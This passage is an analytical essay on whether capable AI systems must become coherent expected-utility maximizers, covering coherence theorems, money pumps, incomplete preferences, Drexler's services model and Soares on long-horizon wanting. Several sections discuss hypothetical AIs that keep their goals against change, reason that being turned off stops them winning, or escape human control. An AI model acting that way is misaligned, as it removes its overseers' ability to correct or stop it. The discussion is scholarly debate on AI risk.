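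The number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty, though. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only two outputs succeed, all zeros and all ones. Success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, but a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the output has to be a music file that sounds good. Many more outputs succeed, so the task counts as fewer bits, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. The first task would be harder for a mind that had to try outputs at random.

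The score also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes this as a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the four best outcomes in the earlier example together had a 50% chance of happening anyway, reaching one of them would show 1 bit of optimization instead of 8. Choosing a baseline therefore raises a problem similar to choosing a reference machine for Υ.

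Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimization in a single domain. His definition accounts for resources, which Legg and Hutter keep out of theirs. The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. The definition given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, excludes wealth and power because it counts only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, adds that whether a system has a goal depends on an observer's stance toward it. For example, a thermostat's user may see it as trying to keep the room at a certain temperature.

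### Planning skill and utility functions

Other definitions in this family give more detail about how an agent succeeds. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is the choice of suitable means to a given end. This description leaves the end open. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants.

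Under this definition, a more intelligent agent is a better planner, so part of the mechanism claim is true by definition. But then good results alone no longer prove that an agent is intelligent. *Superintelligence 9*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, suggests that an agent might get what it wants without true beliefs about the world, just as natural selection might favor false beliefs that help an animal survive. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a single scale of general mental effectiveness. Evidence that a machine is intelligent in either of these senses isn't necessarily evidence that it plans well.

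Some defenders go further and argue that every meaningful definition of intelligence needs a utility function. Success requires a ranking of outcomes, and some sets of preferences don't provide one. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no best drink, so no choice of drink counts as getting what they want. On this view, anything with real preferences has consistent ones, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a utility function can represent them. An expected utility maximizer would then rank highest on any acceptable scale of intelligence.

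The argument shows that whoever grades an agent needs a consistent standard of success, but not that the agent follows one. A chess program might choose some moves by deep search and others by a crude rule, such as giving check whenever it can. An observer can grade every move by whether it helps to win the game, even though the crude rule often picks bad ones. Measuring optimization power also requires only a consistent ranking, which satisfies just some of the theorem's four axioms. Yudkowsky himself wants a definition that lets people recognize intelligence without first assuming that a system has a fixed utility function, or any at all.

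### The reply that the definition only fixes a scale

Defenders can best answer the charge of circularity by conceding that "higher scores are closer to AIXI's score" is true by definition and saying they never meant it as a discovery. The definition only sets a scale, and their substantive claim is that developers will build systems that score high on it.

This claim could turn out false if progress stalls, or if developers find it more profitable to build thousands of narrow systems like Deep Blue, each with a very low Υ. But a machine that does well almost everywhere would be worth a great deal, so developers have a reason to try to build one. Engineers can also aim at the ideal directly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter recommends starting from a general principle and deriving practical approximations. He reports that one approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe,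 Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Those games cover very little of the set of all computable environments, so the result shows that the approach can work on a small scale, but not how high a Υ it could achieve.

If the forecast is right and developers build systems that score close to AIXI, the score claim holds for those systems, as long as everyone has agreed on a reference machine. The behavior claim needs a further argument, because a high total score limits how much reward an agent loses by departing from the ideal but not how often it departs, as with agent B in the ten-round coin game.

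The definition supports the mechanism claim even less, and this follows from its defenders' own principles. Yudkowsky wants a definition of intelligence to separate form from function. He objects that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, is like defining flight as being indistinguishable from a bird. Anything that passed would fly, but the definition wouldn't help anyone build an airplane. Once form and function are separate, engineers can succeed with designs that look nothing like a bird, so a high score no longer shows which design they used. Legg and Hutter accept this when they say that a lookup table would count as intelligent.

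A defender who also wants to support the mechanism claim could start by pointing out that Block's table is far too large to build, and that practical limits may rule out many other designs too. The defender would still have to show that the remaining designs work like an ideal agent, with goals, a model of the world and a way of planning.

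## The case that the convergence claim is empty

Critics make two separate objections to the convergence claim, and answering one may not answer the other. The first is that the claim is trivial, because every agent already maximizes some utility function and so can't become more of a maximizer by becoming more capable. The second is that the argument for the claim equivocates, using "capable" or "intelligent" in two different senses.

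### A creature that only twitches

A creature that lies on the ground and twitches left or right once a second for ten seconds perfectly maximizes some utility function, even if its twitches are random. One such function gives a point for each second in which the creature makes the twitch it actually made. The creature scores 10, and any other sequence of twitches would score at most 9. The example appears in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

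The general recipe covers what an agent would do in every situation, as well as what it happens to do:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The utility function must also stop awarding points once the agent first departs from the creature's actual behavior, as a researcher who had published the same construction pointed out. Suppose the creature's tenth twitch sends it off a ledge and breaks it. Without this rule, holding still in that second would lose one point but let it survive for five more seconds and finish with 14 points instead of 10. With the rule, holding still earns only 9.

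The method works equally well for a rock, a thermostat or a chess champion. Each perfectly fits the function constructed for it, so greater capability can't improve the fit.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses this construction against a common argument for expecting dangerous AI. The argument says that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility must follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. People couldn't spot such a mistake in an agent much smarter than themselves, because the agent would have spotted it first. So a superintelligent agent will look to people like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers are dangerous. Shah accepts everything but the last step. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes even the theorem about dominated strategies. Shah objects that the known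 dangers come from agents that pursue goals or explicitly maximize a reward, and the twitching robot does neither.

For example, many people worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. This worry makes sense for functions that describe a goal but get an important concept wrong, which are a small and special group. A function that gives 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to the rest would be slightly wrong but nearly harmless if its only error were giving 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe.

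Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fill the gap. If someone's choices between ten outcomes never run in a circle, a ranking of the outcomes holds the same information as a list of all 45 pairwise choices. The theorem shows that ten utilities are also enough to describe every choice between the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, provided the choices obey its axioms. But it doesn't limit what those utilities are. And if the outcomes are whole histories and nothing is left to chance, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking, which an observer can supply by putting the actual history on top.

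Shah later wrote that "intelligence implies EU [expected utility] maximization" is true but "vacuous". He does not conclude that AI is safe. He thinks developers probably will build goal-directed systems, but for reasons that concern developers and their methods. It is logically possible for a machine to contain a superb model of how the world would respond to each of its actions and still choose its actions without using the model, though nobody would want to build such a machine.

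### Restricting the utility function

The natural reply to the triviality charge is to disallow utility functions made to fit the behavior. One way is to let utility depend only on the current state of the world, not on the path that led there. Some behavior then counts as inconsistent. Suppose a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler is back at the start and $150 poorer, which makes no sense if only location and money matter. But if utility can depend on whole histories, the trip is consistent with a preference for traveling in circles.

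The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that defenders don't get what they need by counting either whole histories or only states. If whole histories count, any observed behavior is coherent. If only states count, the definition excludes ordinary human aims. For example, an author may want at least one person to read a book every year for the next thousand years. The world doesn't have to contain evidence of success at any single moment, since records can disappear or be forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

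Ngo adds that observers would struggle to catch an agent being incoherent even if only states counted. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent, and one with strange enough initial beliefs may have had a good reason for what looks like a mistake. Nobody returns to exactly the same state, either, since the traveler comes home older and with memories of the trip. Most people would call it inconsistent to refuse an ice cream and accept it a second later, but the second offer leads to a state with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. An observer has to decide which differences matter before calling the two offers the same, and there is no theorem for deciding this. Ngo recommends giving up formal coherence as a predictor of real behavior and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

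One commenter on Ngo's argument proposed a less personal rule, under which two histories count as the same outcome if no optimization process likely to exist in our world would favor one over the other. Presumably none would favor one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so no utility function over these outcomes can rank the actual sequence above the others. This rules out a utility function made to fit the twitching, but a robot that is indifferent to everything would still count as coherent, so the rule also needs a limit on indifference.

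Another restriction is to count only simple utility functions. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, but the function for the twitching creature is in effect a list of all its twitches. The researcher who repaired the construction argued that behavior with no pattern would require a lookup table larger than the universe, so real machines can't be that arbitrary. Shah replied that a random number generator attached to some motors is easy to build. A simple machine may therefore have no simple utility function.

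Shah agrees that the argument for danger works if one assumes that an agent cares about something simple, but he says this assumes goal-directedness from the start. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have derived goals from the theorem, but it doesn't apply to the restricted convergence claim that more capable systems fit simple utility functions better. That claim could be false, so the restriction answers the charge of triviality. However, the claim has no support until someone compares systems.

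### Whether the description helps to predict

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez grants that every object in the universe maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior. He thinks it matters more whether modeling something as a maximizer is a good idea. He argues that when it is, the thing's behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

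The twitching creature fails this test because nobody can write down its utility function without already knowing every twitch. The function is therefore useless for prediction, and no better than saying "it twitches at random." A chess program passes because someone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it will beat them, even if they can't foresee any of its moves. Yudkowsky set a similar requirement for measuring optimization power, and some formal measures of goal-directedness also compare a goal-based description with a rival one.

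This is a better answer to the triviality charge than banning certain functions, because it explains why the made-to-fit function is worthless. But the result depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the chess program's code and enough computing power could predict every move without mentioning goals. A defender who adopts this test has to specify the observer and the rival descriptions, then show that the goal-based description does better against those rivals as systems improve.

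### Adding a premise about training

Some defenders deny that they ever argued from intelligence alone. Yudkowsky's version, for instance, is about "sufficiently optimized" agents. In a 2026 comment on Shah's post, a critic objected that the construction misses the point, because training that scores an AI on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. A utility function that assigns high value to circular histories might make such behavior count as rational, but training would still remove it.

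Another commenter replied that this supplies the missing premise. The argument has to establish both that an agent cares about outcomes and what a highly competent agent of that kind will do. Training may well establish the first part, but that premise has to be stated, because an agent could also be very good at satisfying a desire to act at random and never plan. Shah has taken much the same position. He no longer raises the twitching robot as an objection once someone gives a reason, such as training or demand from users, to expect an agent to care about outcomes.

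So this reply concedes the triviality charge and makes a different claim, to which the charge doesn't apply. It can also avoid the charge of equivocation, because "optimized" describes how a system came about, not how capable it is. The defender then has to show that the capable systems people build have gone through enough optimization of the right kind.

### Capable systems without a utility-maximizing mind

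In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues against using a rational agent as the model for advanced AI. He grants that consistency in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is a reasonable condition for an optimal agent, but notes that it is easy to meet. A system that never acts, or acts only once, meets it. So does a translation program that always gives the same output for the same text. Engineers could improve such a program from poor to superhuman, and it would meet the condition equally well throughout. It would also never need preferences about anything beyond the text it was given.

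Drexler thinks theorists derived the rational agent from a human decision maker by removing human values and limitations but keeping the role that a mind plays in guiding a person through life. He would count a coordinated pool of services as general, high-level AI if it could do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and automate the development of better AI. Some services might compete, with one proposing plans and another criticizing them, and a group of rational agents need not maximize any single utility function. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he called this possibility "superintelligent non-agents".

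Part of this repeats the triviality charge, but Drexler also suspects that a substantive convergence claim would be false. He accepts that mind-like, rational systems may be an attractor, a kind of design that others tend to turn into, but he doubts that most highly capable designs start close enough to such systems to become them. He also concedes that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, so he takes their unintended emergence seriously.

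Later developments only partly fit Drexler's picture. In 2019 he expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but large language models now combine translation, programming and planning in one network. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his later review of the report, he repeated his criticism of rational-agent models and maintained that AI services had kept expanding both within and beyond language models, though he acknowledged that research groups aspire to build unitary superintelligent agents. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) attributes people's intuitions to the biological origin of every intelligence they had known. One network that does many jobs is not necessarily one agent with one goal, so language models count against his forecast of specialization more than against his criticism of rational-agent models.

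Drexler also complains that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with competence at tasks. Engineers can separate the two. A training algorithm may improve a system without itself acting in the world, and the finished system may then act without learning further. Calling both the algorithm and the system "intelligent" comes close to equivocation.

### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

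The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring the charge of equivocation against the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

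Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which humans have and a superintelligence would have more of. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, for example, requires an intellect far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon count Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental, along with AIXI, which cannot revise the rewards it pursues.

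They then try each meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both, the second premise becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and an intellect superior to humans in every domain should be able to wonder too.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the first premise becomes doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that bribing people, getting electricity or killing opponents could help it win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give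 up a battle to win the war. A Go program that starts to consider its power supply is reasoning like the general, and they see no reason why it should conclude "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent AI could consider any thought that a person can, including the thought that it has the wrong goal. But suppose an AI that wants to maximize paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge "better" by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has, and would usually find that keeping its present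 goal leads to more of them.

There are exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and any paperclips it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the new goal. The maximizer would then switch for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström also allows that his argument would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. He is skeptical that all three conditions hold.

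Häggström admits that his own reasoning is somewhat circular. When a biologist asked why the AI couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström replied that such an AI would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That reply assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the thesis that high intelligence and hostile goals can go together in theory, and then write as though they had shown that the combination is likely. A defender of the convergence claim could make the same mistake by proving that a capable machine could be a utility maximizer and then predicting that it will be one.

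### Testing the convergence claim for equivocation

Müller and Cannon's test also applies to the three-step argument from capable machines to theorems about ideal agents, which fails if "capable" has its everyday sense in the forecast and its defined sense in the convergence claim. Keeping to one meaning gives these results:

| Meaning of "capable" in both steps | People will build highly capable systems | Highly capable systems are close to the ideal agent |
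|---|---|---|
| Good at the work people want done | Supported by progress so far | Needs evidence |
| Scores close to AIXI on the universal measure | Needs evidence | True by definition, but only of the score |

This charge is less damaging than Müller and Cannon's objection to the argument for existential risk. They hold that one of that argument's premises is false or at least doubtful on either meaning of "intelligence". Using one meaning consistently in the argument for convergence leaves a step unproven, but evidence could still establish it. The charge succeeds only against someone who tries to defend convergence without that evidence.

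Häggström's reply does not show that a system with many ordinary skills scores close to AIXI. Even if every such skill serves some goal, the skills may serve goals in environments that have almost no weight in the universal measure. A better translation program has more instrumental skill in Häggström's sense, but it need not resemble an agent that plans across all computable environments.

Under Müller and Cannon's account of general intelligence, greater capability might also lead away from the ideal. If general intelligence includes the ability to question and replace one's own goals, a more capable system might fit a single fixed utility function less well. Häggström explains why a paperclip maximizer would resist such a change, but he assumes a system that already judges everything by one final goal, so his explanation can't show that other systems will acquire one as they become more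 capable. He attributes people's changing goals to confusion about what they want, not to superior intelligence, and leaves open whether people have final goals at all.

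## The case that selection pressure produces convergence

Some defenders base the convergence claim on a causal process, so they don't need any particular definition of intelligence. They expect that the training, redesign and competition that make AI systems capable will also remove certain kinds of mistakes. The systems that remain would then behave more like an ideal agent. This prediction could turn out to be wrong.

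### Paying to go in a circle

These mistakes are dominated strategies, meaning that the agent had another strategy available that was better in some way and worse in none. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a cent to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays one cent for a banana, another for a carrot and a third for an apple again, leaving it with an apple and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent. If it had refused every trade, it would still have the apple and the dollar.

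Yudkowsky points out in the Arbital article on sufficiently optimized agents that this is a loss if the agent consistently prefers more money to less, even if its other preferences are muddled. It doesn't matter which food is really best.

Yudkowsky builds a second money pump from the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people depart from expected utility theory. Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99, and the player holds one of these gambles:

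| | 00 to 89 | 90 | 91 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble B | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer B. Most people also prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, which is exactly the choice between A and B for someone who knows that the number is at least 90. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, they require

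0.09 × U($5 million) > 0.10 × U($1 million)

U($1 million) > 0.90 × U($5 million)

and multiplying the second line by 0.1 gives the opposite of the first.

To turn this into a loss, suppose a switch determines which gamble the player holds, and it starts at A. The player pays a cent to move it to B. Then someone rolls the die for the first digit. If it isn't a 9, the player wins nothing with either gamble and has wasted a cent. If it is a 9, the player now prefers A, pays another cent to move the switch back, and collects $1 million, ending up two cents worse off than if they had left the switch alone.

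### How the losses might disappear

Yudkowsky predicts that strong optimization will weed out incoherent behavior that wastes money, and several processes could do this. An agent that pursues goals would prefer to stop wasting money. Reinforcement learning would strengthen less wasteful behavior, and so would a selection process that scores agents for fitness. Each process can respond to the particular losses that incoherence causes, so none of them has to aim at rationality itself.

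He doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation. Suppose a lemma B would help an agent prove a theorem A. If the agent is asked how likely A is, it may not think of B and may give a low probability. If it is then asked how likely A and B are to both be true, the question reminds it of B and it gives a higher probability. The two answers are inconsistent, because A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, and the agent received no new evidence about the world between the questions.

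Yudkowsky therefore settles for a weaker conclusion, that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence. If a mistake is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent has the resources to find and remove it. This limited version of the behavior claim allows for mistakes that people can't foresee and mistakes that do the agent no harm, and it doesn't cover how the agent works inside.

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay about the twitching creature, describes a similar pressure but makes a weaker claim about it. She thinks it could act through the agent itself, the people or procedures that produce the agent, or competition between agents. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for evening access,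 when it could have had unrestricted access for $5.

An observer could always invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. Grace replies that the program's real preferences matter, and those are whatever inside it produces its choices. If it favors better memberships and lower spending but weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has a conflict that it or its makers have reason to fix. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving now, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agree.

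Grace also guesses that fixing such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Fixing this is more likely to leave it valuing a red ball at twelve blue balls than to make it want some exact sequence of trades. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing one another's policies.

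Coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences may have a similar effect. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but also that engineered systems sometimes achieve quickly what took evolution a very long time.

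### When "sufficiently optimized" becomes circular

Yudkowsky's prediction is about "sufficiently optimized" agents, so its content depends on how people decide which agents qualify. His summary says the optimization must be strong and general enough to "reliably eliminate" behavior that is dominated by easily available alternatives. Taken literally, this makes part of the prediction true by definition, because an agent optimized that much would no longer show such behavior. The whole prediction becomes circular if someone calls an agent sufficiently optimized because they see no incoherence in it.

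Convergence claims are no longer circular if people measure optimization by what went into a system. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) treats optimization power as the amount of work and resources that go into making a system capable, including human engineering, the selection of better systems over worse ones and the use of AI to improve AI. An investigator could add up the computing power and labor behind two systems before examining either one's choices. Survival in competition would also work as a criterion, since an investigator can establish that a design has outlasted its rivals without knowing whether its preferences are consistent.

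With a criterion like this, the prediction can fail, and Bales thinks it already fails for some institutions. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Bales suggests that boards keep voting this way because the circles rarely do much harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He calls the evidence only suggestive, and boards differ from trained machines. But the example shows that a system can survive strong competition while keeping this form of incoherence.

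Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents that are cognitively powerful but not sufficiently optimized, such as a system that runs fixed algorithms on vast computing power and cannot improve itself. He also allows that some kind of optimization might produce a highly advanced agent without removing one form of incoherence. He therefore advises against a method of building safe AI that depends on coherence and has no fallback.

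The exception is harmless if investigators can identify the exempt systems by how they were built. But if defenders invoke it only after a powerful system turns out to be incoherent, no system can count as evidence against their claim.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

The money pump may not convince an agent that it is making a mistake, because the agent paid each cent for a trade it considered an improvement. An observer can describe the outcome as three cents lost for nothing or as three improvements at a cent each, and it isn't obvious why the agent should prefer the first description.

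The difficulty can spread to everything the agent values. Suppose it regards an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. Each amount is then as good as an apple, so by its own standards the agent loses nothing when it buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1. It would have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. Grace acknowledges that an incoherent agent might not want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such agents often do.

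Making its preferences consistent can even look harmful to the agent. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. For the successor to be consistent, it must lack at least one of these preferences. If it instead prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A rather than C, which the original AI will regard as paying for something worse.

A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a critique of the focus on utility maximizers, wrote that agents will tend to resolve conflicts between the things they currently care about, but won't want to become maximizers of a single utility function, because that would mean giving up some of those things. Someone else replied that such agents might still build maximizers as separate machines, much as people are now building AI systems with designs unlike their own.

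These objections mostly concern agents that reform themselves. Training that penalizes running in circles works without the agent's agreement, and so does competition. The argument is therefore strongest for incoherence that lowers the score in training, and much weaker for an agent that has finished training and must find its own reasons to change.

### The missing theorem

Selection against dominated strategies leads to expected utility maximizers only if every other kind of agent is liable to follow dominated strategies. Many writers have said that "coherence theorems" prove that they are. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but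 they constrain beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent can already rank its options.

That assumption matters because an agent may have incomplete preferences. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap doesn't count as an expected utility maximizer.

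These agents also face a money pump, but they can avoid it. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. They swap both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have to it, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But their preferences didn't require either trade, and they can prevent the loss by following the rule of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent that knows which trades are coming and plans ahead can follow this rule without acting against its preferences.

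*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to Thornley, states a precise version of the missing theorem and disproves it. The conjecture is that in any game with a hidden state, every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated by some other strategy. The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. The player may pass, or may play and count up to a number they choose. If they play, they lose if their number matches the hidden one and win if it doesn't.

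No strategy dominates passing, because whichever number the player might pick, the hidden number could be the same, and passing would then have been better. But passing never maximizes expected utility either. Let a be how much better winning is than passing, and b how much worse losing is. Picking a number that has probability p of being the hidden one is better than passing when

(1 − p)a − pb > 0, or equivalently p < a / (a + b).

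There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some have probabilities as small as anyone likes. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player can find a number safe enough to pick.

A commenter objected that someone who always passes still misses out on free money, and conjectured that such strategies become rarer in richer environments. The article reports that the original claim does hold for games in which only the first action matters, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

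Defenders also have some replies to Thornley. A commenter on the same article imagined a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse and refuses them all under Thornley's rule. If she can't compare being single with being married, she has not followed a dominated strategy, but she may have missed a good marriage. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. Training with a numerical reward could also supply some of the missing pressure, since the reward ranks all outcomes even if the agent doesn't. An agent that can't decide between two options would lose reward whenever it took the one with the lower score.

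This last reply replaces the money pump with a premise about training. Without such a premise, agents with incomplete preferences would survive even perfect selection against dominated strategies, as would expected utility maximizers, so capable systems would have no single ideal to approach.

### Whether coherence is worth its cost

Bales grants that the other money pumps work and asks whether advanced AI would really become immune to them. He first notes that continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, has no money pump behind it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. This may be strange, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it never faces a guaranteed loss.

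He then argues that immunity is worth less than it seems. Circular preferences among rare minerals cost an agent money only if someone else knows about them, wants to exploit them and has minerals to trade. Anyone that determined can usually take the agent's money another way, such as by lying or by knowing more about the deal, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against either.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Engineers who remove a harmless inconsistency could have used the same effort to make the system better at finance. No realistic machine can calculate expected utilities exactly over a detailed description of the world, because there are too many possibilities. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits, so we shouldn't expect optimization to produce it.

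He keeps a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes AI toward approximating an expected utility maximizer, especially in the situations it meets most often and where exploitation is a serious danger. This version no longer predicts convergence in all situations, but it is easier to test. It implies that a heavily trained trading system should be more consistent about the trades it makes every day than about odd hypothetical ones. If the system were equally inconsistent about both, that would be evidence against the selection argument.

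The weaker claim still depends on facts about particular kinds of training. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks which environments and objectives select for coherence, and how strongly. One commenter expected that training a system to predict text would produce a very broad objective that concerns only the next output, and that reinforcement learning would produce a narrower one. Two systems that received the same amount of optimization could therefore be under different pressures toward a single goal, so measuring optimization power by resources alone may not be enough.

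### Long tasks and wanting

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares links capability to goals more directly. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answers that the models' lack of wants and their poor performance on long projects were more or less the same fact. He expects them to act more as if they want things as they get better at long projects.

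Soares means "want" in a behaviorist sense, without any claim about feelings or internal states. An AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He argues that a long project in an unpredictable world requires something similar, because plans keep going wrong and a system that switched targets after every setback would rarely finish.

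Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 3* again defines wanting as behavior that steers reliably toward certain outcomes. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also on the site, describes commercial pressure toward such behavior. It says that companies have retrained lazy AI systems to push harder, and that difficult work such as developing medical cures will require still more initiative.

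Soares calls the connection between success and wanting "almost tautological", and for a single task this seems right. If the task is to reach a target despite obstacles, an AI that succeeds already counts as wanting the target, in his sense. Watching an AI finish a project therefore can't confirm the connection. A reviewer on the same forum, who accepted the point, said that investors who complain that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals and observers who are relieved about it are making the same observation. The point is still useful to the relieved observers, because it means engineers are working to remove the limitation that reassures them.

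Soares's argument becomes an empirical claim if performance on long tasks and the ability to get around obstacles are measured separately. A long task may contain few obstacles. A program that copies a million records in a fixed order may do work that would take a person months, yet stop at the first damaged record. An investigator could rank systems by the length of the tasks they complete under normal conditions, then introduce unfamiliar obstacles and count how often each system gets around them. If Soares's argument is right, the systems that do well on the first test will also do well on the second, at least when the tasks involve the open world.

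Critics of the post objected that arguments about AI risk involve a different kind of wanting. A language model may suggest good ways to reach any goal in its prompt, and adapt them when something goes wrong. It then wants the goal in the behaviorist sense, but the user can change the goal by changing the prompt. One critic accused Soares's side of equivocating, because the definition makes long-horizon success sufficient for wanting, while the danger comes from goals that people can't see or control.

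Part of the reply is that nobody can write out a complete plan for a complicated project in advance. A biologist would need a separate branch for every possible result of every experiment, including how to rethink the theory after each surprise, so the project needs a reasoner that keeps working as results arrive. The critics answered that people could consult such a reasoner at each step and could train it without rewarding the final outcome. For a six-month project, a human might review each hour of work and reward actions that look useful. The AI might then aim to satisfy the reviewer and have no goal for the end of the six months. It is unknown whether this would work as well as training on final results. A defender could also say that the whole arrangement, including the reviewer, still pursues a long-term goal, though that goal may belong to the arrangement and not to the AI.

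A *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a simpler objection through a parable in which an adventurer remarks that a key opens a lock without desiring to. This is a good answer to the claim that every useful tool must have desires. It is less effective against Soares, because his claim is about systems that try another approach when the first one fails, which a key doesn't do.

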